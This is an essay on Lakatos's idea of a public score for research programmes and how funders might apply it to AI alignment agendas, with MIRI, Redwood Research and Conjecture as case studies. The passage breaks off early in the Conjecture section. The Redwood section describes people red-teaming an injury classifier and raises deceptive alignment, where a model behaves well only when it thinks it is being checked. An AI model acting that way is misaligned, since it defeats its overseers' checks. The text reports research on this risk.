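# Public scorekeeping of AI alignment agendas: retrospectives, negative results and what they tell funders

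## What did Lakatos want recorded about a research programme?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Its results are hard to judge because, as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) mentions in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, methods that work on today's models may not hold up on more capable ones. A group can therefore pursue an idea for years, with mixed results, before anyone can say whether it was any good. In the meantime, funders have to decide whether to keep paying for it.

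Philosophers of science know this situation from older sciences, where researchers often held on to theories that were failing tests and sometimes turned out to be right. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born professor of logic at the London School of Economics, gave an influential account of when they may do so. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), a posthumous collection of his papers, he allowed scientists to continue with a failing line of research as long as they kept a public record of its failures.

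Lakatos was arguing against Karl Popper's much stricter rule, that a theory is scientific only if its defenders can name an observation that would refute it, and that they must drop the theory once that observation is made. Lakatos thought this rule condemned much of the best science. Astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravitation even though everyone in the field knew, when he published it, that it could not properly explain the motion of the moon. They also kept Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun. It implied that the nearer stars should shift a little against the farther ones over the year, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), nobody detected that shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after his book came out.

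Lakatos wanted a rule that would excuse the Newtonians without also excusing people who explain away every failure. He got one by judging research programmes instead of individual theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share some central claims while their other claims change. You can learn little about such a series from a single failed test, and much more from what it has done over a number of years.

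### A planet off its orbit

Lakatos returned most often to Newton's programme. Its three laws of motion and law of gravitation make up what he called the hard core, the claims that a programme's members agree not to give up when a test fails. These four laws alone imply nothing about what anyone will see in the night sky. To get a prediction, an astronomer has to add assumptions about where the planets are and how heavy they are, how the atmosphere bends light, and whether the telescope works. These assumptions form the protective belt, and the programme's members blame them, rather than the laws, when a prediction fails.

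Suppose the hard core H and the auxiliary assumptions A together imply an observation O, and O does not occur. It follows only that H and A are not both true. Newton's followers chose to keep H and look for the mistake in A, which is logically permissible.

Lakatos made up a story to show how far scientists can go in protecting a theory from contrary evidence. A physicist before Einstein's time uses Newton's theory to calculate the path of a newly discovered small planet, but the planet strays from it. He keeps the theory and suggests that a second, unknown planet is pulling on the first. He works out its mass and orbit and asks an astronomer to look for it. The second planet would be too small for any existing telescope to detect, so the astronomer applies for a grant to build a bigger one. Three years later the telescope is ready and shows nothing. The physicist now suggests that a cloud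 of cosmic dust is hiding the planet, and asks for a grant to send up a satellite. The satellite finds no cloud, so he suggests that a magnetic field may have disturbed its instruments. A new satellite finds no magnetic field. Either the physicist then thinks of another auxiliary hypothesis, or the case is "buried in the dusty volumes of periodicals" and nobody mentions it again.

Although the physicist looks absurd, astronomers found Neptune by making his first move, which was to infer an unseen planet. Later in the same essay, Lakatos cites his invented story as a small model of progress because each prediction eventually comes true, whereas in the first telling none does. The change of ending matters to funders because the agency that paid for the telescope and the satellite would have seen the same string of failures in both versions, at least for some years.

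A healthy programme also has a plan for developing, which Lakatos called its positive heuristic. This is a set of hints, only partly spelled out, about how to change and improve the protective belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like sun. That arrangement violated his own third law, so he had both bodies revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave the sun and planets a size, made them spin and wobble, and finally included the planets' pull on one another. No awkward observation forced the early steps. He knew when he made each model that it was false, and roughly what would replace it. He started to worry about the data only towards the end. Researchers with a plan like this can reasonably set aside a list of unexplained results for a long time.

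### Progress and degeneration

To the physicist's credit, every excuse he makes for the straying planet commits him to something that could be observed. If there is a second planet or a dust cloud, a good enough instrument should find it. Lakatos based his standard on this.

Lakatos considered a series of theories in which each adds to or reinterprets the previous one to deal with an anomaly, while keeping whatever its predecessor got right. The series is theoretically progressive if every new theory also predicts a novel fact, one that nobody expected from existing knowledge. It is empirically progressive if some of these predictions come true. A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions, and degenerating if its changes yield no novel predictions or only ones that fail.

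Anyone can check at once, by reasoning, whether a new theory predicts more than the old one did, but finding out whether the extra predictions are true may take indefinitely long. Lakatos therefore asked for theoretical progress at every step but empirical success only now and then.

Under this standard, a programme gets no credit for agreeing with familiar facts, such as that dropped stones fall to the ground, however many times they are observed. Newton's theory earned credit through the return of Halley's comet. Edmond Halley used the theory and observations of a short stretch of the comet's path to calculate, decades ahead, when it would come back, and it came back on schedule after he and Newton had died. No rival theory of comets could have produced that date. One popular view at the time held that comets were warnings from an angry God, and Kepler had thought that they travelled in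 straight lines and so would never return.

Lakatos at first counted a prediction as novel only if the predicted fact was new. Under that test, Einstein got no credit for explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for almost a century. Lakatos's co-author Elie Zahar amended the test to include known facts that a programme was not designed to explain. The amended test counts Mercury's orbit in Einstein's favour, because he had not designed his theory with Mercury in mind.

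A researcher could cheat by attaching an unrelated but true prediction to a failing theory and claiming that the theory now had new content. To rule this out, Lakatos required changes to come from the programme's own plan. In a footnote he classes a programme as degenerating even when it anticipates novel facts, if it does so by patching. This requirement is the least mechanical part of the standard, since two informed people can easily disagree about whether a change was a patch or the next step in the plan.

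### The public score

None of this sets a date for giving up on a programme. In "The History of Science and its Rational Reconstructions" (1971), Lakatos writes that it is very difficult to decide when a programme has degenerated hopelessly, and that a side which is lagging badly may still make a comeback. He concludes that stubbornness is more reasonable than most philosophers had allowed, but adds the condition that the scores of the rival sides must be "recorded and publicly displayed at all times" (collected papers, p. 113).

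Lakatos repeated the point in a radio lecture that the Open University broadcast in 1973. He said that scientists can honestly keep working on a degenerating programme in the hope of reviving it, as long as they keep its record public. In the 1971 paper, he accepted that a scientist may take such a risk, but objected to denying the programme's "poor public record" or deceiving oneself about the risk.

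A degenerating programme can recover, and one such recovery embarrassed Lakatos's own school. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that the environmental programme in IQ research was degenerating. That programme attributed differences in test scores between groups to environment rather than heredity. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of large rises in scores from one generation to the next within the same populations. Heredity could not explain those rises, and the environmental programme took the lead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the episode an own goal, but grants that Lakatos's theory allows for such reversals. The episode is a good reason not to treat a programme's score as final.

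Lakatos doesn't list what the score should contain, but his other remarks settle much of it. He wrote that scientists should record failed predictions even though they need not act on them. The score also needs dates, because he thought it "all-important" which programme anticipated a fact and which one fitted it in afterwards. The followers of Copernicus predicted that Venus would show phases like the moon's, while the followers of Tycho Brahe, who believed the earth was at rest, accounted for the phases only after people had seen them. A record without dates would show two theories that agree equally well with what people saw through the telescope. The record also has to cover more than one programme, since scientists judge a programme against its rivals, and a new fact that one programme successfully predicts is a problem for the other.

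Two further entries follow from the definitions. To tell whether a change was progressive, a reader needs to know what the researchers altered after a failure and what the altered version predicted that the old one did not. If Zahar's amendment stands, the reader also needs to know which problem the programme's founders set out to solve, in order to separate the facts they designed the theory to explain from those it turned out to explain as well. Researchers have to write most of this down before the results arrive, because if they reconstruct their expectations afterwards, they cannot reliably say what surprised them.

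In a note on page 117, Lakatos attached consequences to the public score. Thomas Kuhn had complained that the standard was empty unless people could apply it at the time, and Paul Feyerabend that without a time limit it was a verbal ornament. Lakatos replied that both men were confusing the appraisal of a programme with advice about what to do. He then advised that people who stick to a degenerating programme can do so "mostly only in private". Editors of scientific journals should refuse their papers, which will tend to contain either solemn restatements of their position or verbal adjustments that make the counterevidence disappear, and "[r]esearch foundations, too, should refuse money."

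This is severe, given that Lakatos said a few pages earlier that losing programmes could make a comeback, but he softens it in a footnote. He admits that such decisions will sometimes be controversial and says they call for common sense. He compares the philosopher to a judge directing a jury. The judge tells the jurors what to look for, but they may still disagree about whether a particular fact was novel, and there must be a possibility of appeal.

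The advice to editors is also in tension with the demand for openness. If journals reject everything from a losing programme, its failures may never be published. Lakatos probably meant only the papers he describes, which restate the programme's position or repair it by changing the wording. A paper that plainly reports a failed prediction does neither, and it would be hard to keep a public score without such papers.

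### Alignment agendas

The closest thing to a research programme in AI alignment is an agenda, a sustained plan of research meant to make AI systems do what people intend, with stated assumptions and goals. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists dozens of them. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other. It assumes that true claims are ultimately easier to argue for convincingly than false ones, and its researchers could treat that assumption as a hard core and change the rules of the debate whenever an experiment disappoints. AI companies pay for a large share of alignment work through their own staff. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) ranks the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as by far the biggest funder of AI safety outside the companies. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work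 on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. One new alignment organisation, Resolution, is to get $160 million. Governments contribute too. UK AISI runs a £27 million fund, with money from governments, companies and philanthropists, which chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. These funders can learn how earlier agendas have gone from what the researchers themselves have published. Some researchers have written retrospectives, in which people who worked on an agenda say how it went, and others have published negative results, findings that a method did not do what they had hoped. Since 2021, researchers have also published a run of updates on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report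 what it knows when people cannot check the answer.

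## Can a public score tell a funder what to do?

Even if every alignment group kept the public score that Lakatos wanted, complete and up to date, a funder could read all of it and still not know whether to renew a grant. Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher at Berkeley and a close friend of Lakatos, thought this difficulty defeated Lakatos's whole theory. They planned a joint work in which Feyerabend would attack the idea of scientific method and Lakatos would defend it. Lakatos died in 1974 without writing his half, and Feyerabend published his own in 1975 as *Against Method*.

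### Why not wait a little longer?

Feyerabend raised this objection in "Consolations for the Specialist" (1970), though he sides with Lakatos there on almost everything else. Popper would drop a theory at its first failed test. Lakatos gives it time, and Feyerabend wanted to know how much. If there is no limit, the standard never requires anyone to stop, because an apparent decline may be the start of a long advance. A limit of, say, ten years will sometimes cut off a programme that would have recovered in the twelfth. Lakatos had made the same complaint about Popper's rule, and setting a later deadline doesn't answer it, because Feyerabend's question, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?", applies to any deadline.

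Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos's standards are either empty, since nobody knows when to apply them, or open to the same criticism Lakatos had made of Popper. In his view, Lakatos could keep them only as a "verbal ornament", a reminder of the days when people thought they could run science by a few simple rules.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates the dilemma in terms of grants. If funders must cut off every programme with a bad score, they will end some that would have recovered, and Lakatos's method will exclude some of the best science, just as Popper's did. If they may keep funding those programmes anyway, they can use Lakatos's method to rate a programme as bad, but the method never requires them to drop it. In practice that is hard to tell from Feyerabend's slogan "anything goes", by which he meant that no stricter rule will satisfy people who want a rule of method that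 excludes none of the science they admire.

Feyerabend argued that nobody can predict how long to wait, because a new theory and the sciences needed to test it often develop at different speeds. Nobody could have expected Copernicus's astronomy, the telescope and a correct account of how people see through telescopes to arrive together. Until all three had arrived, the astronomy would conflict with some observations whether or not it was true. Feyerabend also mentioned the physicist D. C. Miller, who repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment. The original experiment had failed to detect the earth's motion through space, and Miller's results conflicted with that finding. Physicists took about 25 years to explain his results satisfactorily. A foundation that gave three-year grants would have faced eight renewal decisions in that time.

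### Appraisal and advice

Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not telling anyone what to do. In a footnote to his 1971 paper, he says that earlier writers had hoped for a mechanical book of rules for solving problems, whereas a modern methodology only appraises solutions that already exist. He likens this to the difference between "ought" statements and value judgments. A critic can call one novel better than another without telling anybody to read it. On this view, a programme with a bad score may continue, so the method doesn't end any programme that might have recovered. But funders are also free to ignore the score, so Feyerabend's charge that the method is an ornament still stands.

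Lakatos did not keep to this position. On the page with that footnote he describes the rules of a methodology as a code of scientific honesty "whose violation is intolerable", and later in the paper he offers rules for the "elimination" of whole programmes. He then advises foundations to refuse money to degenerating programmes. Few scientists can continue for long without a salary or a journal that will print their work, so their freedom to persist would be of little use.

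Feyerabend noticed this too. *For and Against Method* (1999), Motterlini's edition of the letters between Lakatos and Feyerabend, opens with an imaginary dialogue that paraphrases their published arguments. In it, Feyerabend complains that Lakatos proposes liberal standards and then has editors and foundations enforce them conservatively. If Lakatos retreats to asking only for honesty, Feyerabend says, he is like someone who lets a thief steal as much as he likes and praises him for admitting it. The dialogue also borrows a joke from Alan Musgrave, a former student of Lakatos, about a cookbook author who explains how to make a good pizza and then tells readers to do whatever they like, as long as they keep a record of it.

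During the last six years of his life, Lakatos saw drafts of Feyerabend's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his surviving letters to Feyerabend contain cheerful threats but no counterargument.

A scientist can perhaps accept an appraisal without acting on it, but a funder needs advice of some kind. UK AISI's alignment fund turned down most of its applicants and had to choose on some basis. To get from Lakatos's score to a decision, a funder needs an extra premise. Suppose programme A has made novel predictions, some of which came true, and programme B has made none. To conclude that A should get the money, the funder must also assume that programmes that have progressed so far are more likely to progress in future. Lakatos admitted that his methodology needed a principle of this general kind, to connect success at the "game" of science with getting nearer the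 truth. He called it an inductive principle and offered it as a conjecture, without proof.

Musgrave tried to rescue the theory from "epistemological anarchism" in *Method or Madness?* (1976). He argued deductively, against Lakatos and John Worrall, another philosopher of the same school, that a methodology ought to advise scientists as well as appraise their work. *Musgrave's "Appraisals and Advice"* (1978), a critic's reply, disputes the premises of that argument. The critic adds that defeating the argument would achieve little, because Lakatos was also wrong to refuse to give advice.

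Part of the trouble is that Feyerabend's dilemma treats the choice as all or nothing, while a funder can split a budget. Motterlini, drawing on work by Lakatos and Worrall, has the Lakatos of his dialogue suggest that the scientific community should give most, but explicitly not all, of its money and talent to the progressing programme. This fits Lakatos's own remark that a scientist may rationally work on either of two competing programmes, or on both. Dividing the money this way also answers much of Feyerabend's objection, at least for funders. The score is more than an ornament because it changes what they do, and the programme with the bad score survives on a smaller budget.

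How much smaller is a separate question. Suppose a funder gives a stalled agenda a 10% chance of succeeding and a progressing one a 50% chance. If success would be equally valuable in both cases, the progressing agenda is five times as good a bet. If the stalled agenda's success would be worth ten times as much, the stalled agenda is twice as good a bet. These numbers are invented, but any funder has to make similar guesses. Lakatos's score bears only on the chances of success, through the inductive principle, and not on what success would be worth.

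The two sides also disagree about how often programmes recover. Motterlini's Lakatos says that nobody in the history of physics has turned round a badly degenerating programme while a progressive rival was available. His Feyerabend points to the moving earth, an ancient idea that astronomers had long thought ridiculous when Copernicus revived it. They may both be right, since an idea can return centuries later inside a new programme after the old one has ended, but that would be of little use to the old programme's funder.

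Musgrave co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Lakatos. The entry, revised in June 2026, mentions his own attempt to solve Feyerabend's dilemma, then calls the dilemma "still, very much, an open problem".

### The IQ verdict

Some of the best-known case studies from Lakatos's school dealt with contests whose winners were already known, such as Copernicus against Ptolemy. Peter Urbach's "Progress and degeneration in the 'IQ debate'" (1974) applied the school's method in a situation more like a funder's, because the dispute it judged was still going on. It rated the environmental programme in IQ research below its hereditarian rival. The verdict was contested, and *On Urbach's analysis of the 'IQ debate'* is a published response to it.

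James Flynn's "Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations" (1987) reversed the verdict thirteen years later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the generations he compared as genetically identical, since the higher scorers were the children or grandchildren of the lower scorers, so heredity could not account for the gap in scores.

Urbach may well have read the record correctly as it stood in 1974. His verdict described the programme's past, so the reversal doesn't refute the method. But it counts against using a verdict of degeneration as a forecast, as a funder would. A foundation that followed Lakatos's advice in 1974 would have refused to fund the side that was ahead in 1987.

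The Encyclopedia put the environmental programme ahead because heredity could not explain Flynn's results, although environmentalists had not predicted them. Zahar's amendment, which gives a programme credit for explaining known facts it was not designed to explain, may justify that ranking. But a funder waiting for a successful prediction might have seen no sign that the programme would recover.

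The IQ case is only one case, so it can't show how often programmes that are behind recover. Estimating that would require collecting many verdicts on unresolved disputes and checking them decades later. Still, the case supports keeping some money in programmes that are behind, especially when one new body of data could change the verdict. It also supports being lenient with young programmes, as Lakatos recommended.

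### Scoring an argument

Urbach had test scores to work with, but some alignment research has no experimental results because the systems it concerns don't exist yet. One person proposes a way of training a model safely, and another thinks of a situation in which it would fail. Lakatos defined progress by novel facts, so if his definition is taken literally, an agenda of this kind would get no credit, however good its arguments were.

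Lakatos did not take it so literally. In a footnote to his best-known paper, he says that the ideas of progress and degeneration apply to any rational discussion, and gives two examples from his own writings. *Proofs and Refutations*, his early work on mathematics, describes a non-empirical programme that progressed, and a later essay describes one that degenerated, the attempt to build an inductive logic.

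*Proofs and Refutations* is a dialogue between a teacher and students about a conjecture on polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The conjecture is that V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher presents a proof, and the students respond with counterexamples. One is a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. Counting both the inner and outer surfaces gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

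Someone who wants to save the conjecture can declare that a hollow cube is not really a polyhedron. Lakatos called this monster-barring, and he later listed it among the ad hoc changes that add nothing to a theory's content. A determined defender can do the same with every new counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the conjecture then ends up saying only that V − E + F = 2 for polyhedra for which V − E + F = 2, which is irrefutable but uninformative.

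A mathematician can instead use the counterexample to examine the proof. If it breaks one of the proof's steps but not the conclusion, the proof needs a better step. If it breaks the conclusion but none of the stated steps, the proof must rest on a hidden assumption, which the mathematician has to find and state. If it breaks both, the mathematician can make the broken step a condition of the conjecture.

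Adding a condition to a conjecture narrows it, sometimes more than necessary. The original conjecture required that a solid's vertices minus its edges plus its faces equal 2. A picture frame is a block with a square tunnel through the middle, whose front and back each consist of four pieces that meet at the corners, and its total is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Limiting the conjecture to solids without tunnels excludes the frame, but it also excludes solids that satisfied the conjecture. For example, a cube with a square hole drilled through it, so that two of its faces become flat rings, has a total of 16 − 24 + 10 = 2.

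It is better to look for a rule that also covers the awkward solids, and mathematicians eventually found one. As long as no face has a hole in it, V − E + F equals 2 for each separate surface, minus 2 for each tunnel. The rule gives 4 for the hollow cube and 0 for the frame. It also covers the drilled cube if you draw an edge across each ring. For a frame with two windows it predicts −2, which you can check by counting. The original counterexamples have become instances of a more general theorem, and this is about as close as pure mathematics comes to a successful novel prediction.

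A funder can read the record of a theoretical agenda in the same way. The number of counterexamples matters less than how the researchers responded to each one. They have made progress, even without running an experiment, if they find the assumption that failed and replace it with one that also handles cases nobody had raised. If they reply only that the method works as long as the model never behaves that way, they may have excluded the counterexample without improving the method.

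Researchers can make steady progress and still drift away from the problem they set out to solve. Rudolf Carnap, the leading figure in inductive logic, wanted to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. This required solving smaller problems, which led to still smaller ones. He solved enough of them for the programme to look busy and successful, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he ended up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Most philosophers thought Carnap had won his long debate with Popper, and one of them wrote that he deserved an A+ by the standards of ordinary academic marking. Lakatos still thought the programme was degenerating, because its problems had become less interesting than the one it started with. He said that in extreme cases, researchers solve only problems they created while working on the original one.

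Lakatos was happy for a research programme to solve a different problem from the one it started with, if the new problem was more important. To tell whether a group has made that kind of change, a funder needs the group's original question in writing, preferably dated.

### Appraisal data

An alignment agenda may produce only a few serious predictions in five years, too few to summarize usefully in a score, so a funder will have to read about each of them. Scoring is easier for academic journals, which publish enough papers to count. *Progressive and degenerative journals* (Dunleavy, 2022) borrows Lakatos's labels and uses two existing measures, the mistake index and the scite index, to help judge whether a journal is in a progressive, degenerative or stagnant phase. Even there, Dunleavy calls the criteria preliminary and wants people to use them alongside older measures such as citation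 counts.

A usable record contains the seven items listed below. They are the appraisal data, the facts a funder needs to judge whether an agenda is progressive or degenerating. The list is this reference's own reconstruction from the arguments of Lakatos and his critics. Groups that depend on grants have an obvious reason to leave some of these facts out of the record.

1. The claim that the group holds fixed, together with the question it set out to answer. Without these a reader can't tell a change in the protective belt from a change of subject.

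2. Dated predictions, written down before the results and precise enough to fail. Lakatos quotes the psychologist Paul Meehl, who observed that better experiments usually make a theory's test harder in physics and easier in psychology. If a theory predicts only that two groups will differ somehow, a large enough sample will nearly always bear it out.

3. The outcome of each prediction, including the failures and the tests that nobody got round to running.

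4. Changes that the group made afterwards, and what the new version predicts that the old one did not.

5. Known counterexamples, with the group's response to each. The response should make clear whether the group excluded the case, found the faulty assumption or left the problem open.

6. The people, time and money that went into the work. Lakatos accepted that programmes may develop at different speeds for reasons outside the science. Two researchers who have found nothing after a year have told a funder much less than thirty who have found nothing after five.

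7. How rival approaches did on the same task, over the same period if possible. A modest result may look better once a funder learns that everyone else failed.

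## What do researchers say when they look back on their own agendas?

Most alignment researchers who have published retrospectives wrote them as blog posts for colleagues and donors, and mixed the research with news about staff, offices and money. Some of these posts contain dated predictions, plain admissions of failure and guesses at the cause. The fullest come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Redwood Research, Conjecture and the researcher John Wentworth, and deal mainly with work done between 2015 and 2025. Other retrospectives include David Matolcsi's on the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and one by Google DeepMind's interpretability team on its turn away from sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding features in a model's internal activity.

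### MIRI's forecasts

MIRI is the oldest of the four. According to its January 2024 strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Yudkowsky decided he had been completely wrong about this, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, a mathematical theory of how a reasoner should think and decide when it is part of the world it reasons about.

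For a few years, MIRI kept something close to a public score of its research progress. *2018 research plans and predictions*, published in March 2018, lists three years of forecasts next to the grades MIRI later gave itself. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, had forecast progress in five areas on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). Eight of his 15 forecasts matched the grade exactly, and five missed by two points or more.

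MIRI also regrouped its research areas that year, which made its forecasting record look better. Soares had expected little progress in 2016 on Vingean reflection, the problem of how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. He forecast a 1 for it and a 3 for each of two other problems, and the grades were 4, 1 and 2. MIRI then merged the three into a single area with a forecast of 3 and a grade of 4, so the forecast looked only one point off. MIRI pointed this out and also printed the old categories so that readers could see the errors.

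The scorecard had weaknesses. The same small group made the forecasts and graded them, nobody had written down what would count as "modest" progress, and one big result raised a grade more than many small ones did. It also left out any research that MIRI did not expect to make public soon, an exclusion that became much more important eight months later.

In *2018 Update* (November 2018), Nate Soares described research directions that MIRI had begun the year before. The most ambitious was to find entirely new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure of small repeated corrections by which modern AI systems learn. MIRI wanted a method that people could understand and direct from the start. It also hoped to find parts of thinking that researchers could make fully transparent, and to test some of the deeper alignment problems in software.

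Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", by which he meant reaching the point where one can think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He wrote that when he was ten, he had wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. By 20 he no longer had such confusions, because he could learn from mathematicians like Georg Cantor who had cleared them up. He thought that people's ideas about "aiming" a powerful AI at a goal were still at that earlier, confused stage.

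He was hopeful about the new work. Nobody at MIRI expected it "to die soon", and some thought it might eventually open a way to attack the whole list of basic alignment problems. He also admitted that the evidence for progress was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. The closest thing in the post to a testable prediction was that the work would not die soon, and this proved wrong in about two years.

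In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He also wrote that progress was too slow, given how soon he thought very capable AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to new experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported more gently that MIRI had not made as much concrete progress as it had expected.

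Soares's admission that the theory itself might be at fault is unusual, and it goes beyond adjusting the protective belt. But the beliefs that had led MIRI to the project survived. In 2018 Soares had argued that AI built on principles like today's would be too opaque to align, and in 2020 MIRI's leaders said that disappointment with their own work had not made them less pessimistic about other people's. These positions are consistent, because the failure of a hard approach doesn't show that an easier one works. For the same reason, three years of research at MIRI didn't test the belief that had motivated it.

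The 2024 strategy update quoted the "largely failed" verdict and announced a bigger change, with most of MIRI's effort now going into public communication and persuading governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, said MIRI was doing this because he and his colleagues had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and politicians had taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI expected. For example, an article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week. One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote, saying MIRI had more to offer in the longer run through research than through public communication. Some technical work continued, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

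MIRI kept its central assumptions but changed how it acted on them. If researchers cannot make AI safe in time, it makes sense to ask governments for more time. A funder of alignment research would have to judge the new work on quite different evidence, such as changes in policy.

### A programme without a public score

In the same 2018 post, Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected the release to make AI safer.

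Soares mainly worried that an insight into alignment might also help people build dangerous AI faster. He thought a good theory of alignment might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic uses upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, so that a programmer knows how large the rounding errors can get. It doesn't make any program faster, and an alignment theory like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought nobody could tell in advance which of the two a theory would resemble, so MIRI should be prepared to wait a very long time before releasing results.

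Soares had practical reasons too. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they flinched from ideas that might prove dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, with a promise that the discussions would stay private. Writing up ideas for outsiders took time, and Soares felt that MIRI was in a hurry. He also doubted that anyone would miss much, since most scientists could do without Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations.

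Soares acknowledged that MIRI would get less feedback, find it harder to recruit and collaborate, and have more trouble raising money, because donors would struggle "to know whether our work is worth supporting". He expected most of these drawbacks to take full effect, but thought MIRI could now withstand them, partly because money had become less of a constraint.

This policy directly conflicts with Lakatos's condition that the score be public, since MIRI's donors had to rely on MIRI's word. His examples were about planets and comets, so he never had to consider what to do when publishing a result might be dangerous.

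Some of Soares's reasons for keeping results private don't justify keeping the score private too. The danger argument applies to the technical content of the research, but it is hard to see how a list of goals and dates would help anyone build an AI. MIRI had graded three years of its own work from 1 to 5 without revealing any theorems, and it could have graded the undisclosed work the same way. The point about Faraday's notes applies to readers who want to use the ideas, whereas a donor only wants to know whether the research is making progress. The argument from freedom of thought is better, since researchers who must publish a grade every year may start choosing problems that will earn a good one.

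Secrecy also made the failure less useful. Soares considered three possible causes, and nobody outside MIRI could help him choose between them. Other researchers would have benefited from knowing which approach to avoid if the theory was wrong, and somebody else might have done the work better if MIRI had carried it out badly. MIRI's 2020 update contains no technical account of what had been tried, though MIRI had a reason to hold back because some of its staff were still trying to rescue the project. A year later Wentworth blamed MIRI's slow progress on its asking not quite the right questions. He was judging by its published work on agent foundations, and MIRI had warned that its published work was not representative of the whole.

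A large funder may be able to see results privately. Soares wanted to keep the option of sharing them with selected groups, and Open Philanthropy once had outsiders review MIRI's papers before making a grant. Such an arrangement would inform that funder but not other donors.

### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, a younger organisation, set itself a much narrower goal and stated it clearly enough that anyone could see whether it had been reached. Buck Shlegeris described the project in September 2021, a few weeks after he and five full-time colleagues had started on it. They wanted to stop a language model that writes the next sentence of a story from ever describing an injury, without making it a worse writer. Injuries stood for catastrophes, such as an AI deceiving its makers, that people could recognise when they saw them but could not check for every time.

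They first trained a classifier, a second model that estimates the chance that a person would say a proposed sentence involves an injury. Unless that chance is low enough, the system discards the sentence and tries another. To make the classifier more reliable, the team used adversarial training, in which people look for sentences involving injury that the classifier wrongly accepts, and the researchers add these to its training data and repeat the cycle.

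Redwood Research wanted a classifier so reliable that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of producing an injury, and planned to offer a bounty to anyone who found one. Shlegeris didn't set an exact level of reliability, but suggested "enough nines that we had to do something novel and interesting to get there". An early version wrongly accepted a story in which the narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, followed by the sentence "It had the effect that you'd expect."

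The team reported its results the following May. Before any filtering, about 2.5% of the model's sentences contained an injury. With a strict threshold, the classifier cut this to an estimated 0.003% before adversarial training. Training on several thousand adversarial examples brought the figure to 0.002%, with large error bars. It also doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier using Redwood's software tools, from 13 minutes to 26. Redwood Research presented this as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only when its inputs suggest that people are training or checking it.

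By those figures, ordinary training and a strict threshold had reduced injuries by a factor of more than 800, and adversarial training added only a factor of 1.5 at most. One reader asked in the comments whether the project had worked. He had hoped that failures would become many orders of magnitude harder to find, and he thought a doubling was close to no change. Daniel Ziegler of Redwood replied that he had also hoped for more. He thought the team had made more progress on attack than on defence, and noted that 4,900 examples from the tool-assisted attack were not many for a model of that size.

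Redwood later added a note at the top of the report saying that its tone had been "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results". In a second account, about four months after the report, the team said that the project had fallen well short of its aim. One researcher had needed only about 40 minutes to write a passage with a graphic death that the classifier rated as almost certainly harmless. The classifier had barely learned from the adversarial examples. At a 50% threshold, it passed more than 99% of a held-out set of the contractors' rewrites, although people had labelled most rewrites of this kind as injurious. The first report had also suggested that the tools cut the effort of finding failures about a thousandfold. Another reader objected that this figure compared contractors using the tools with random sampling. A fairer test, against contractors without the tools, gave a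 factor of two.

The team blamed its own choices. The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, so the classifier never trained on the worst ones. The team had updated the classifier only once while the final round of examples was coming in, so contractors could keep reusing the same trick. The task was also a poor choice, because a small model could miss an injury simply by not understanding the story, and that kind of mistake has little to do with alignment. For these reasons, the team did not think it had shown that adversarial training fails. It still considered the method one of the most promising, and moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check.

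All of these are changes to the protective belt, and Lakatos would have asked what they predict. At least one leads to a prediction. The team proposed tasks in which a model can cause harm only if it understands what it is doing, and expected a model with the right incentives to avoid such harm easily. If such a model kept failing anyway, the team could no longer blame the failures on misunderstood stories.

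### Conjecture after eight months

Conjecture, a London company, started in March 2022 with three founders and five employees. That November it published *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), which is harsher than anything from Redwood or MIRI and concludes that most of the company's efforts "have not made meaningful progress" on alignment.

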